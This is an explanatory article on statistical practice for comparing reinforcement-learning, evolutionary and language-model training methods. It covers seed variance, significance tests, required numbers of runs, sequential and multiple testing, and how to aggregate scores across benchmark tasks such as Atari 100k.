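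Across all four training stages, ES has the smaller SD in 15 of 16 comparisons. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because all 16 come from the same six training sequences and are far from independent. With three runs, the SDs must differ at least 6.2-fold to be significant. Only five of the 16 comparisons meet that threshold, all in favour of ES, and none of the four in the table is among them.

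The measurements also have a problem. Hoy and colleagues list the untrained model's accuracy alongside each method's results. The model is the same in both cases, so its scores should vary equally little. On mathematics, however, its accuracy is 61.4 ± 0.35 in the ES results and 66.2 ± 4.01 in the GRPO results. The SD is larger on the GRPO side for all four tasks, even though GRPO had not yet trained the model, and the difference would be significant under the variance-ratio test for Countdown and mathematics.

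Some of GRPO's apparent unsteadiness must therefore come from testing. Perhaps each GRPO seed drew different test questions, which would produce an SD of about 2 points on a 500-question test. If test noise and training variation are independent, removing the test noise reduces GRPO's final SD on mathematics from 5.8 to √(5.80² − 4.01²), or about 4.2. On chemistry the correction is negligible, because the untrained model's SD was only 0.68. So ES may well be steadier in accuracy, but by less than it appears from the tables. The BoolQ comparison is also weaker, because the untrained model scored 1.2 points higher in GRPO's tests than in ES's.

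On one measure, however, the ES runs varied almost four times as much as the GRPO runs. For each run, Hoy and colleagues divided the drift on tasks outside the current training by the drift on the task being trained. This ratio was 0.53 ± 0.41 for ES and 0.23 ± 0.11 for GRPO. With three runs each, this difference in spread isn't significant either.

Reliability also depends on when the model is tested. After the chemistry stage, GRPO's accuracy on BoolQ was 82.1 ± 8.0, so its worst run scored between 73% and 77%, well below the untrained model's 85%. This was probably the run whose KL divergence jumped to 4.431, and if so, the drift harmed its accuracy. The next stage trained on BoolQ itself. The SD then fell to 1.3, and the average KL divergence from the original model on BoolQ questions fell from 1.90 to 0.19. A team that stopped after the chemistry stage could therefore have released a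 bad model, even though the problem disappeared with the next stage of training.

### Steadier, or just closer to the ceiling?

*TurboEvolve* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) presents an LLM evolutionary search that asks the model for several programs in each call, and describes it as more stable than OpenEvolve. With five runs per method on each of eight tasks, TurboEvolve had the best mean on every task and a smaller SD than OpenEvolve on most. If the two methods were equally variable, TurboEvolve would still have the smaller SD on at least five of the eight tasks 36% of the time, so a majority is weak evidence that it is more stable.

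Another of their comparisons shows that spreads are much harder to compare than means. On a problem where lower scores are better, TurboEvolve reached 0.3306 ± 0.0029, and a variant that requested each program separately reached 0.3474 ± 0.0043. The means differ by about four times the larger SD, which is convincing even with a handful of runs. But the larger SD is only 1.5 times the smaller, and with five runs of each method the ratio would have to reach 3.1 to be convincing. An 80% chance of detecting even a twofold difference in SD requires nearly twenty runs of each method.

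A small SD can also be a by-product of good scores. In one task, packing 26 circles into a square, the best programs all score close to 2.636. When every run gets near that value, the scores can't vary much. A weaker search that stops at various points below it will look less stable, even if its random choices matter no more than those of the stronger search. In such cases the lower SD mostly reflects the higher mean.

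### The average of the worst runs

*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) proposed measuring the width of a distribution with the interquartile range (IQR), the difference between the 25th and 75th percentiles, and its bad tail with conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance also called expected shortfall. CVaR is the average of the worst fraction α of scores. If scores are normally distributed with a mean of 70 and an SD of 8, the worst 10% of runs score below 59.7, and their average, the CVaR at α = 10%, is 56.0.

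The IQR ignores the highest and lowest quarters of runs, which is why the paper pairs it with CVaR, the average score of the worst runs. For method A both quartiles are 100, so the IQR is zero and the method looks perfectly reliable, but the worst fifth of its runs average zero, so its CVaR at 20% is zero. Method B always scores 85, so its IQR is also zero, but its CVaR is 85.

With few runs, CVaR loses most of its advantage. The worst 10% of five runs is half a run, so in practice the estimate is the minimum, which is too high on average. In the normal example, the expected minimum of five runs is 60.7, almost 5 points above the true CVaR. Choosing a larger α helps a little. In the five example scores, the worst 40% is two runs, 60 and 66, which average 63. But an average over the worst 40% of runs no longer describes rare disasters.

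Later papers use these measures for several different kinds of variation, and only some of them concern separate runs:

- *Never Worse, Mostly Better* (2019) applies CVaR to drops in performance during a single training run. A method can do well on this and still give very different results from one seed to the next.
- *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) computes the IQR across training runs, but applies CVaR to repeated tests of one finished program.
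- *Domain-driven Metrics for Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a study of epidemic control, merges dispersion and several CVaR scores into one reliability score. Adding this score to its own measures hardly changed the ranking of the algorithms. A merged score does make it harder to see whether an algorithm is erratic throughout or has rare failures.

The distinction also affects the evidence on ES. *Beyond Expected Return* (2023) compared ES with two reinforcement-learning methods, SAC and TD3, on simulated walking robots, using ten seeds. In one test with random noise in the robot's actions, SAC had a typical return of 7,360 and ES had 4,386, but ES scored far higher once the score included a heavy penalty for spread. The ES programs were also more reproducible as measured by the IQR. However, that spread is between repeated attempts by the same trained program. It matters to someone using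 the robot, but it does not show whether a second ES training run would produce an equally good one.

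## How many runs does it take to show that one method is better?

Two groups of runs of the same method can differ enough to look like two different methods. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated running robot ten times with TRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, and changed only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and plotted each group's average learning curve. The curves were clearly separated, and a t-test averaged over the whole of training gave a p-value of 0.0016. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the methods are the same, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05.

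The difference is probably less surprising than the figure of 0.0016 suggests, because the many points on a learning curve all come from the same few runs. Also, of the 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, six always give a significant difference in a permutation test (explained below), barring ties, whatever the ten scores are. The experiment therefore shows that a significant difference can arise by chance, but not how often this happens.

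Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, measured how often a statistical test finds a difference between two groups of runs of the same algorithm. They first gave an example in which two groups of five runs of the same program produced a p-value of 0.031 by chance. They then drew many random pairs of groups from 42 runs of one algorithm and tested each pair. With five runs per group, Welch's t-test found a difference slightly more than 5% of the time, and a bootstrap test did so about 10% of the time. A suitable test keeps false alarms close to the nominal 5%, but that is still a lot in a field that publishes thousands of comparisons.

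In recent work on language models, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* reran one training recipe with new seeds as a control, because its earlier comparisons had assumed that a second run would score the same as the first. The variation between training runs was about twice the sampling variation that error bars usually show.

### Comparing two methods step by step

Suppose a new method scored 60, 66, 68, 76 and 80, as in the first section, and a baseline scored 55, 57, 61, 62 and 65. The means are 70 and 60, and the standard deviations are 8 and 4.

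Welch's t-test divides the difference between the means by its standard error:

standard error = √(8²/5 + 4²/5) = √(12.8 + 3.2) = 4

t = (70 − 60) / 4 = 2.5

How large t must be depends on the degrees of freedom, which reflect how well the runs pin down the two SDs. Welch's formula gives

(12.8 + 3.2)² / (12.8²/4 + 3.2²/4) ≈ 5.9

The comparison has 5.9 degrees of freedom, rather than the 8 it would have if the two methods had equal SDs, because most of the uncertainty comes from the five runs of the new method. The 95% multiplier is therefore 2.46, and the confidence interval for the difference is 10 ± 9.8, or 0.2 to 19.8. The p-value is 0.047.

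The 95% intervals for the two means, 60.1 to 79.9 and 55.0 to 65.0, overlap even though the difference between the means is significant. Checking whether error bars overlap, as many readers do, is a poor substitute for calculating an interval for the difference.

A permutation test needs no formula for the spread. If the two methods are the same, any five of the ten scores were equally likely to be labeled "new". There are 252 ways to choose those five. In 12 of them, the means of the two groups differ by 10 or more in either direction, so the p-value is 12/252, or 0.048.

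The rank-sum test, or Mann–Whitney test, uses only the order of the scores. One way to calculate it is to compare every run of the new method with every run of the baseline. The new method has the better score in 22 of the 25 pairs. Of the 252 possible ways to divide the ranks between the two methods, 14 are at least as lopsided, which gives a p-value of 0.056.

We can also use the pair count to estimate the probability that a run of the new method beats a run of the baseline. The estimate is 88%, which is much more informative to a user than a p-value. With five runs of each method, its standard error is about 13 percentage points.

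The three p-values fall on both sides of 0.05, but 0.047 and 0.056 are almost equally strong evidence. Researchers who calculate all three and report the smallest will get too many false positives, so they have to choose the test before they see the results.

### What each test is about

| Test | What a small p-value counts against | What to watch for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Welch's t-test | The two true means are equal | It assumes roughly normal scores |
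| Permutation test | The two run distributions are identical | A difference in spread alone can produce a small p-value |
| Rank-sum test | Neither method tends to beat the other, if the distributions otherwise have the same shape | It ignores the size of each win |

A rank-sum test can favour the method with the lower mean, because it uses only the order of the scores. Method A from the earlier sections scores 100 in 80% of its runs and 0 in the rest, and method B always scores 85. A scores higher in 80% of the pairs, so with enough runs the test will favour A, although B has the higher mean. In *Analyzing the Impact of Undersampling on the Benchmarking and Configuration of Evolutionary Algorithms*, Vermetten, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out that published papers often ignore the distinction between a rank-sum result and a comparison of means.

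*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* describes the rank-sum test as a comparison of medians, but this is correct only if the two distributions have the same shape and spread. When its simulations compared a skewed distribution with a symmetric one that had the same median, the test found a difference far too often. More runs made the problem worse because they made the test better at detecting the difference in shape.

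The guide recommends Welch's t-test, which was the most robust test when its assumptions did not hold. Even so, its false-positive rate rose to about 10% in some simulations with skewed scores, regardless of sample size. The guide therefore suggests a stricter significance threshold, such as 0.01, when the shape of the distribution is uncertain. It advises against using the bootstrap test with fewer than 50 runs.

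### Why three runs each can never be significant in a rank test

With three runs of each method, the six ranks can be divided between the two methods in only 20 ways. In two of these, every run of one method beats every run of the other, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value without ties is 2/20, or 0.10. With four runs of each method it is 2/70, or 0.029, and with five it is 2/252, or 0.008.

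A rank-sum test on three runs per method thus cannot reach the 5% level, even if one method scores 10 and the other scores 10,000. In the guide's simulations, the test's power, its probability of detecting a real difference, was exactly zero with three runs at every size of difference.

An exact permutation test has the same smallest possible p-value, since it uses the same 20 arrangements. The guide's version gave a significant result in about a quarter of its three-run experiments when the true means were one SD apart. But an exact test cannot give a significant result at the 5% level with three runs, so the guide's warning against permutation tests with fewer than ten runs probably reflects its implementation. Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues (2023) note in *AdaStop* that permutation tests keep their false-positive rate at any sample size when testing whether two distributions are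 identical.

Welch's test can give a p-value below 0.05 with only three runs of each method, because it uses the distances between scores as well as their order. But that p-value depends on the assumption that scores are normally distributed, and three runs per method are too few to check it.

### Is the drift ratio of ES really higher?

Hoy and colleagues calculated the ratio of off-task to on-task drift for each run. Over three runs each, ES averaged 0.533 (SD 0.407) and GRPO averaged 0.228 (SD 0.108). They report that the ES mean is 2.34 times the GRPO mean and interpret this as greater off-task drift, but note that results varied a great deal between seeds.

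Welch's test gives

standard error = √(0.407²/3 + 0.108²/3) ≈ 0.243

t = (0.533 − 0.228) / 0.243 ≈ 1.25

With only 2.3 degrees of freedom, the p-value is about 0.32, and the 95% interval for the difference extends from −0.63 to 1.24. If the two methods had the same true ratio, about a third of such studies would find a difference at least this large relative to its standard error.

A rank-sum test does not support the claim either. Given these means and SDs, the lowest ES run was at most 0.298 and the highest GRPO run was at least 0.290. The two sets of runs therefore almost certainly overlapped, and if they did, the rank-sum p-value is at least 0.20.

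This is not evidence that the two ratios are equal, because the data are compatible with a very large difference as well as with none. If GRPO's true ratio is about 0.23, the upper end of the interval would put the ES ratio near 1.5, more than six times as high. To support a claim of equality, a researcher would have to decide in advance the largest difference that would be unimportant, then show that the whole interval lies within that margin. With a margin of 0.1 and the observed SDs, this would take about 70 runs of each method, even if the two sample means were identical.

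More GRPO runs would barely help, because ES contributes 93% of the squared standard error. With 17 GRPO runs and still only three ES runs, the standard error would fall from 0.243 to 0.236. The extra computing time should go mostly to ES, even though an ES run in this experiment needs about 3.7 times as much computation as a GRPO run.

Other differences in the same study are so large that having only three runs hardly weakens the conclusion. By the end of training, ES had moved the model's parameters 94 times as far as GRPO. Hoy and colleagues also derived a formula for how far random noise should move the parameters, and in a separate experiment on two models, the measured rate was within 4% of the formula's prediction.

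Two methods can differ even when a comparison over a few runs finds no significant difference. Colas and colleagues compared two versions of DDPG, a reinforcement-learning method, on the simulated runner. One explored by adding noise to the robot's actions and the other by adding noise to the program's parameters. After five runs each, the means were 3,523 and 4,905, and the p-value was 0.10. With ten runs each, the means were 3,690 and 5,323, and the p-value was 0.0037.

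### Calculating the number of runs

The number of runs a comparison needs depends on the size of the true difference relative to the spread. Suppose both methods have the same SD, σ, and let d be the difference between their true means, measured in SDs. With n runs of each method, the standard error of the difference is σ√(2/n).

In large samples, a difference is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For the observed difference to exceed that line 80% of the time, the true difference must lie another 0.84 standard errors above it, or 2.80 in total:

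d × σ = 2.80 × σ√(2/n)

n = 2 × 2.80² / d² ≈ 16/d²

A difference of one SD therefore takes about 16 runs of each method, and half an SD takes about 64. The formula gives slightly too few runs when samples are small, because the SD is uncertain. The exact figure is 17 for one SD, and 6 instead of 4 for two SDs.

If a training setup's scores have an SD of 5 points across runs, detecting a 5-point gain takes about 16 runs of each method, a 3-point gain about 44, and a 2-point gain about 100. GRPO is usually run three times, which is far too few to detect even a 5-point gain.

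The next table shows what common sample sizes can detect. The middle columns come from *A Hitchhiker's Guide*, which simulated Welch's test on normally distributed scores.

| Runs of each method | Power if d = 0.5 | Power if d = 1 | Difference needed for 80% power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 5% | 12% | 3.1 SDs |
| 5 | 9% | 27% | 2.0 SDs |
| 10 | 19% | 55% | 1.3 SDs |
| 20 | 34% | 86% | 0.9 SDs |
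| 30 | 48% | 97% | 0.7 SDs |

The observed gap in the drift ratio is almost exactly one SD. If the true gap is that large, a study with three runs per method had about a one in nine chance of detecting it, and 17 runs per method would have been reasonable.

According to the table, Jakob's minimum of 30 runs for evolutionary algorithms is enough to detect a difference of about 0.7 SDs, and the preferred 50 is enough for slightly less than 0.6. *CRAX*, a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, could not establish the order of its methods with three seeds. On average, its confidence intervals narrowed from about 90% at two seeds to 40% at three and 22% at five, and it concludes that using more than five seeds adds little on most tasks. More seeds do narrow the interval only slightly, but an interval of 22% is still too wide to detect a difference of 10%.

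### Why the calculation is often too optimistic

The formula requires the true SD, which a small pilot study estimates poorly. With three runs, the 95% confidence interval for an SD extends from about half to six times the observed value. The required number of runs grows with the square of the SD, so the true requirement for the drift ratio, calculated as 17 runs, could be anywhere from about five to several hundred.

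Colas and colleagues give an example with a pilot of five runs. If the true SD is 1, the pilot's estimate could easily be 0.6. A researcher trying to detect a true difference of 0.9 would then plan seven runs per method instead of 17. They recommend at least 20 runs in the pilot, and more runs in the main study than the formula gives. Few people training large language models could do that many runs, so using an SD from earlier work on a similar task may be the best available option.

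Their own example also slightly understates the chance of missing a real difference. They calculate that five runs of each DDPG version had a 51% chance of missing a difference as large as the observed one, and ten runs had a 19% chance. These figures assume a one-sided test, which looks for an advantage in only one direction. For the usual two-sided test, the chances are roughly 64% and 31%.

More runs are needed when scores cluster around two peaks. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for AI agents, found that runs on its hardest task clustered around scores of 0.09 and 0.80, with about 60% of runs in the upper group. With ten seeds, the evidence for two separate peaks is suggestive (p = 0.07). If this description is right, it would take about 80 runs of each method to show that a new method raises the share of runs in the upper group from 60%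 to 80%, even though that would halve the failure rate.

The same study shows that the measured spread depends on what changes between runs. It combined three independent draws of training data with eight training seeds each. The seed accounted for at most 10% of the variance, and repeated tests of a finished model gave identical scores. Most of the variation came from the data draw and from differences that neither the draw nor the seed explained. A researcher who trained with 20 seeds on one draw of data would get a narrow interval, but it would apply only to that draw.

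### Why significant results from small studies exaggerate

Low power also exaggerates the differences that reach significance. Suppose the true difference between two methods is 5 points and single runs have a known SD of 10 points. With five runs of each method, the standard error of the difference in means is 6.3 points, so an observed difference must exceed 12.4 points to be significant at the 5% level. Any significant result is then at least about 2.5 times as large as the true difference.

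About 12% of such studies reach significance. Those that do report an average difference of 15.5 points, three times the true difference, and roughly one in forty of them favours the wrong method. With 64 runs of each method, 81% of studies reach significance, and their average difference is 5.6 points, which is close to the true difference.

If journals and readers pay attention mainly to significant results, the published differences from small studies will be too large on average, even if every researcher is honest and every calculation is right. A follow-up study planned around such a difference will have too few runs. It is safer to plan for the smallest difference that would matter in practice.

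### An experiment with 200 runs per setting

Vermetten and colleagues tested how often small samples lead to a bad choice. They used a version of CMA-ES with ten optional modules and four adjustable numbers. CMA-ES is an evolution strategy that adapts the shape of its random noise as it searches. An automatic tuner had searched for good settings on each of 24 standard test functions. For each function, they took the last 33 settings the tuner had generated and ran each one 200 times. Runs that reached a series of targets more quickly received lower scores, which are better.

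They then imitated a typical study. They drew between 2 and 50 of the 200 scores for each setting, picked the setting with the best mean, and compared its mean over all 200 runs with that of the truly best setting. They repeated this 5,000 times for every sample size and function.

With 15 runs per setting, the default on the widely used COCO platform, this procedure often picked a clearly worse setting on the harder functions. More runs always helped, but even with 50 runs the chosen setting could be at least 10% worse than the best one on some functions.

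The main cause was rare bad runs, which small samples often miss, as with DQN in an earlier section. On the function F8, every setting had a small share of bad runs. Suppose the share is 5%. A sample of 15 runs has a 46% chance of containing no bad run, so about 15 of the 33 settings will look too good, and the winner will almost certainly be one of them. With 50 runs per setting, that chance falls to 8%, but there is still a 93% chance that at least one of the 33 settings will have no bad runs in its sample.

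This also makes the chosen setting's reported score too favourable. On F8, its sample mean was much better than its true mean even with 50 runs. On most functions where the sample means were far too favourable, the choice of setting was also poor.

Statistical tests reduced the errors but did not eliminate them. Vermetten and colleagues compared pairs of settings on another function, F9, with 15 runs each. Both the t-test and the rank-sum test gave the wrong answer more than 5% of the time for some pairs, including pairs whose true means differed by up to 60%. The t-test was wrong less often but inconclusive more often. The study judged both tests against the true means, which is a little unfair to the rank-sum test because it does not compare means.

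The true means are also estimates. If one run in a hundred goes very badly, 200 runs will contain about two on average, and some settings will have none. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but this hardly affects the finding that 15 runs are too few on difficult functions.

### Adding runs until the result is clear

Researchers seldom know in advance how many runs they will need. If they start with a few and add more whenever the result is unclear, without adjusting for the repeated tests, false positives become more likely. Suppose someone tests after five runs of each method, stops if p is below 0.05, and otherwise adds five more runs of each and tests again. If the methods are identical, the chance of a false positive is about 5% with one test, 8% with two, 11% with three, 14% with five and 19% with ten, because each test is another chance for a random difference to appear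 significant. With no limit on the number of runs, a false positive would eventually be almost certain.

Mathieu and colleagues designed AdaStop to let researchers add runs without this problem. The user chooses a batch size N, a maximum number of batches K and an overall error rate, such as 5%. After each batch, AdaStop does a permutation test on all the runs so far, exchanging labels only within batches. It divides the error rate equally among the K possible tests and sets each threshold to account for the experiment not having stopped earlier. The total chance of declaring a difference between identical methods therefore stays at or below the chosen rate.

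With batches of five and at most six batches, the significance threshold for each test is 0.05/6, or 0.83%. The smallest possible p-value for five runs of each method is 0.79%, so the experiment can stop after the first batch only if every run of one method beats every run of the other. With batches of four, it could not stop after the first batch even with that result.

Mathieu and colleagues used AdaStop to compare SAC, a reinforcement-learning method, with three others on simulated robots, allowing up to 30 runs of each. On one task, five runs each were enough to find a difference between SAC and PPO. On another, ten runs distinguished SAC from two of the others, but the comparison with PPO used all 30 without finding a difference. They describe SAC and PPO as performing equally there, but "undecided" would be more accurate, for the same reason as with the drift ratio.

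Mathieu and colleagues counted the runs in 18 papers that used these robot tasks, all from a major 2022 machine-learning conference. Eleven papers used three to five runs, and only three used more than ten. An adaptive design would let researchers stop after a few runs when the difference between methods is obvious, and add more only when it is not.

For small samples, AdaStop's guarantee covers only the claim that two run distributions differ, not that their means differ. Mathieu and colleagues therefore advise choosing N and K so that N × K is at least 30, although most experiments can stop sooner. An experiment that stops early also tends to exaggerate the difference, because only a large observed gap can stop it early.

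Programs that tune algorithms already use a related design called racing. They run every setting a few times, drop those that a test identifies as worse, and run the rest more times. In simulations by Vermetten and colleagues, racing was much more reliable than choosing by the means of a small fixed sample, partly because it used more runs. It could still end with a setting more than 20% worse than the best one in the race. Vermetten and colleagues suggest that researchers also consider "safe" tests, which remain valid however often researchers add data.

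### Correcting for many comparisons

Testing many pairs of methods raises the chance of a false positive, just as testing one pair many times does. If there are no real differences, ten independent tests at the 5% level have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive. Comparing every pair among five methods takes ten tests. Comparing only the new method with the other four takes four, so it helps to decide beforehand which comparisons the paper is about.

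The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With ten tests, each needs a p-value below 0.005. This keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%, whether or not the tests are independent, but it makes real differences harder to find.

Correcting for multiple comparisons also requires more runs, because the number of runs limits how small a rank test's p-value can be. With four runs of each method, the smallest possible p-value is 0.029, which is too large even for two comparisons. Five runs of each allow at most six comparisons. Hoy and colleagues' study has 16 combinations of training stage and test task, which would require at least six runs of each method, and only combinations where the two methods' results don't overlap would pass easily.

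Step-down methods are less wasteful. The version in AdaStop first compares the largest observed difference between any two methods with the largest difference between any two when the labels are shuffled. This accounts for comparisons that share runs. If the difference is significant, the program removes that pair and repeats the test on the remaining pairs. It stops at the first pair whose difference is not significant.

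Learning curves also involve many comparisons, though less visibly, because a researcher can test the two methods at every checkpoint and highlight the stretch where they differ. *A Hitchhiker's Guide* suggests fixing a rule before any testing, such as counting one method as better if more than 50 of 100 checkpoints show a significant difference. Testing each checkpoint at the 2.5% level then keeps the overall error rate at or below 5%. If the methods were identical, an average of 2.5 checkpoints per study would be significant by chance, and if 50 or more were significant in over 5% of studies, the average would be higher than 2.5. This argument holds even though neighbouring checkpoints of the same run are strongly correlated.

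## How should results from many tasks be combined?

Benchmarks for reinforcement learning and evolutionary search often contain dozens of tasks. Researchers usually want one score for each method, so they have to summarise twice, once over the runs of each task and once over the tasks. A paper that reports a "median score" may have taken the median at either step, and the two medians measure different things.

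### Why the order matters

The medians in earlier sections were taken over runs and describe an ordinary run on one task. Papers on video games usually take a median over tasks instead. They calculate the mean score on each game and report the score of the middle game. This median does little to reduce the effect of failed runs, because a failed run lowers the mean for its game before the median is taken.

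Suppose two methods each have three runs on three tasks:

| Task | Runs of method C | Mean | Median | Runs of method D | Mean | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20, 20, 80 | 40 | 20 | 35, 40, 45 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 30, 30, 90 | 50 | 30 | 40, 45, 50 | 45 | 45 |
| 3 | 40, 70, 100 | 70 | 70 | 50, 55, 60 | 55 | 55 |

If we take the mean over runs and then the median over tasks, C beats D by 50 to 45. If we take the median over runs and then the mean over tasks, D beats C by 46.7 to 40. With means at both steps, C leads by 53.3 to 46.7, and averaging over tasks before runs gives the same result as long as every task has the same number of runs.

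Averaging over the tasks before taking the median is risky because the result can depend on the order in which the runs are listed. In the order printed above, C's first, second and third runs average 30, 40 and 90 across the tasks, so their median is 40, which is below D's 46.7. But the runs on different tasks are separate trainings, so pairing them by number is arbitrary. Listing C's runs as 80, 20, 20 on task 1 and 30, 90, 30 on task 2 changes the averages to 50, 60 and 50, which raises C's median to 50, above D's.

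### Putting scores on one scale

One game may award ten points for good play and another ten thousand, so researchers rescale the scores before combining them. For Atari games the usual formula is

normalised score = (score − random score) / (human score − random score)

which gives 0 for random play and 1 for an average human. If humans hardly beat random play on some game, the denominator is small and a competent program can get a very high normalised score.

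*Performance Asymmetry in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lim, Sha and colleagues, 2025) averages the scores of four programs on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games that allows about two hours of play per game. The mean over all the games is 1.10, above the human level of 1, but only ten games have an average score above 1. Boxing (6.35) and Krull (5.33) account for 41% of the total, and without them the mean is 0.70.

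The median over the 26 games is 0.67, halfway between the 13th and 14th scores. It can hide very low scores, since it would still be 0.67 if the programs scored zero on the twelve lowest-scoring games.

Researchers also have to choose the reference points for rescaling scores. On Procgen, a set of 16 games, papers often divide a method's score on each game by the score of an older method, PPO. Agarwal and colleagues found that a few games then dominate the mean, and they recommend rescaling between each game's estimated minimum and maximum instead.

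### What 100 runs per game revealed

Much current practice in reinforcement learning goes back to a 2021 study by Agarwal and colleagues. They trained five algorithms on the 26 games of Atari 100k, 100 times per game. For each sample size, they then simulated 100,000 small studies by drawing from these results, and calculated the median over games in each one.

The medians varied so much that the published ones, based on 5 to 20 runs, were often far from the average median for that number of runs. DER may be a better algorithm than OTR, although its published median was worse. The uncertainty became small only with 50 to 100 runs per game. Even with 100 runs, two experiments with the same algorithm could differ by 20%.

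The median over tasks is also biased, so it would be wrong even when averaged over many studies. Suppose two tasks always score 40 and 90, and a third scores 0 or 100 with equal probability. The true means are 40, 90 and 50, so the true median is 50. But with one run per task, the median is either 40 or 90, which averages 65. The mean over tasks does not have this bias. For the SPR algorithm, the expected median with 5 runs differed from that with 100 runs by 0.03, more than a third of SPR's average lead over a rival. If a study uses 5 runs of one method and 20 of another, their medians will therefore have different biases.

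Different scoring rules distorted comparisons even more. CURL had seemed better than DER because its published score was the best of ten evaluations during training, while DER's was not. Another method, SUNRISE, had used the best of eight settings on each game. Agarwal and colleagues gave DER a setting that changed nothing, and picking its best value on each game was enough to reproduce much of SUNRISE's reported gain.

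### The interquartile mean

Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean (IQM) as a compromise between the mean and the median. It pools the normalised scores of all runs on all tasks, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. Ten runs on each of 26 games give 260 scores, of which 130 remain. Method C has nine scores, and a quarter of nine is 2.25, so two are dropped from each end. The remaining scores are 30, 30, 40, 70 and 80, which give an IQM of 50. Method D's IQM is 46.

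The IQM uses half of the scores, whereas the median depends on the size of at most two, so the IQM is more precise on these benchmarks. For SPR, the IQM's expected value changed by only 0.006 between 3 and 100 runs, while the median's changed by 0.05. Poor results on hard games can also lower the IQM. The IQM of the 26 game averages above is 0.65, and it would fall to 0.55 if the twelve lowest games scored zero.

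The IQM's main weakness is that the lowest quarter of runs often comes from the hardest quarter of games. When Lim and colleagues ranked every run of six programs by score, almost all runs on Boxing, Krull and Crazy Climber fell in the top quarter, and almost all runs on Private Eye, Seaquest and Freeway fell in the bottom quarter. The IQM thus removes whole games more than it removes unlucky seeds, and modest progress on the hardest games does not raise a method's score.

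The IQM can also remove failed runs that matter. In *SUN* (2026), a study of exploration methods, one variant ranked second by IQM but fifth by the median over tasks, because some of its runs collapsed on the two hardest mazes. The collapsed runs affected the median more because they had already lowered the mean for each of those mazes. *SUN* presents the IQM's result as a reason to prefer it, because it describes typical performance. But for someone who needs to solve the hardest mazes, the collapses are probably the most important result.

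The interquartile mean (IQM) remains common. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) reports an IQM of 0.96 for its method on Atari 100k, against 0.84 for a strong baseline, BBF, and 0.72 for an enlarged version of BBF. The method beat the enlarged version on 19 of the 26 games, but it beat BBF itself on only 15. If each game were a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 11 would happen 56% of the time. The method's true IQM on these 26 games may well be higher than BBF's, but the win count gives little reason to expect it to beat BBF on a new game.

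### Resampling the runs

A stratified bootstrap gives a confidence interval for any of these summaries. If there are five runs per task, the procedure is:

1. For each task separately, draw five scores at random from its five runs, with replacement, so that some runs appear twice and others not at all.
2. Calculate the IQM, or another summary, from the drawn scores.
3. Repeat this many times. Agarwal and colleagues use 50,000 repetitions.
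4. Sort the results and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of the 95% interval.

"Stratified" means that runs are drawn separately within each task, so every imaginary experiment contains the same tasks. With three runs of a single task, the interval is unreliable because one draw in nine consists of the same run three times. Over 26 tasks, the effects of such repeats largely cancel out. Agarwal and colleagues found that ten runs per task were enough for good intervals across tasks, but that for many single games, even intervals based on 30 runs missed the true mean too often.

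With three runs per task, the intervals are too narrow. The drawn scores vary around the sample mean, so they understate the spread, just as dividing by n instead of n − 1 does in an SD. For a mean over many tasks, the interval is √(2/3), or 0.82, times as wide as it should be. An interval labelled 95% then contains the true value about 89% of the time, or about 92% with five runs. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) still uses three runs per Atari game, and follows the procedure above with 50,000 repetitions. More repetitions make the calculation smoother but add no information about the method.

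Resampling cannot produce a failure that did not occur in the original runs. On two tasks in *CRAX*, the interval from three seeds was narrower than the one from twenty because the first three runs happened to give similar results.

### Performance profiles and the optimality gap

A performance profile shows the whole distribution of scores by plotting, for every score τ, the share of runs across all tasks that scored above τ. The curve crosses 50% at the median of all runs, and if no score is negative, the area under it equals the mean. A single extreme run can move the curve only slightly at any point. When one method's curve lies above another's everywhere, every reasonable summary favours that method, but on large benchmarks the curves usually cross. On a longer Atari benchmark, for example, Agarwal and colleagues found that IQN seemed better than Rainbow at normalised scores above 2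 and worse below.

Optimisation researchers have used a different version for longer, in which the horizontal axis shows how many times worse than the best method a result is. Barreto, Bernardino and Barbosa (2010), in *Probabilistic Performance Profiles for the Experimental Evaluation of Stochastic Algorithms*, explain it with this example, where the numbers are costs and the best cost on each problem is 1:

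| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Problem 4 | Problem 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithm 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Algorithm 2 | failed | 5.5 | 5.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Algorithm 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6.5 | 8 |

At a tolerance of 1, the profile gives the share of problems on which each algorithm is best, which is 60% for the first, 40% for the second and 0% for the third. At a tolerance of 6, the second algorithm solves 80% of the problems and the third solves 60%. The second algorithm's failure keeps its curve below 100% at every tolerance, so it needs no arbitrary penalty.

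But if the second algorithm's results of 5.5 rose by 10% and the third's results of 6.5 fell by 8%, the third would lead 80% to 40%. Because random algorithms vary this much from run to run, Barreto and colleagues replace each yes-or-no entry with the probability that a run stays within the tolerance. Researchers can estimate this probability from repeated runs.

The optimality gap measures how far scores fall short of a target, usually 1. With a target of 1, a score of 0.3 contributes 0.7, any score of 1 or more contributes zero, and the gap is the average contribution. The gap for the 26 game averages above is 0.43. Doubling the Boxing score would raise the mean by 0.24 but leave the gap unchanged. The measure makes sense if human-level play is the goal, but Lim and colleagues object that it ignores all progress beyond that level.

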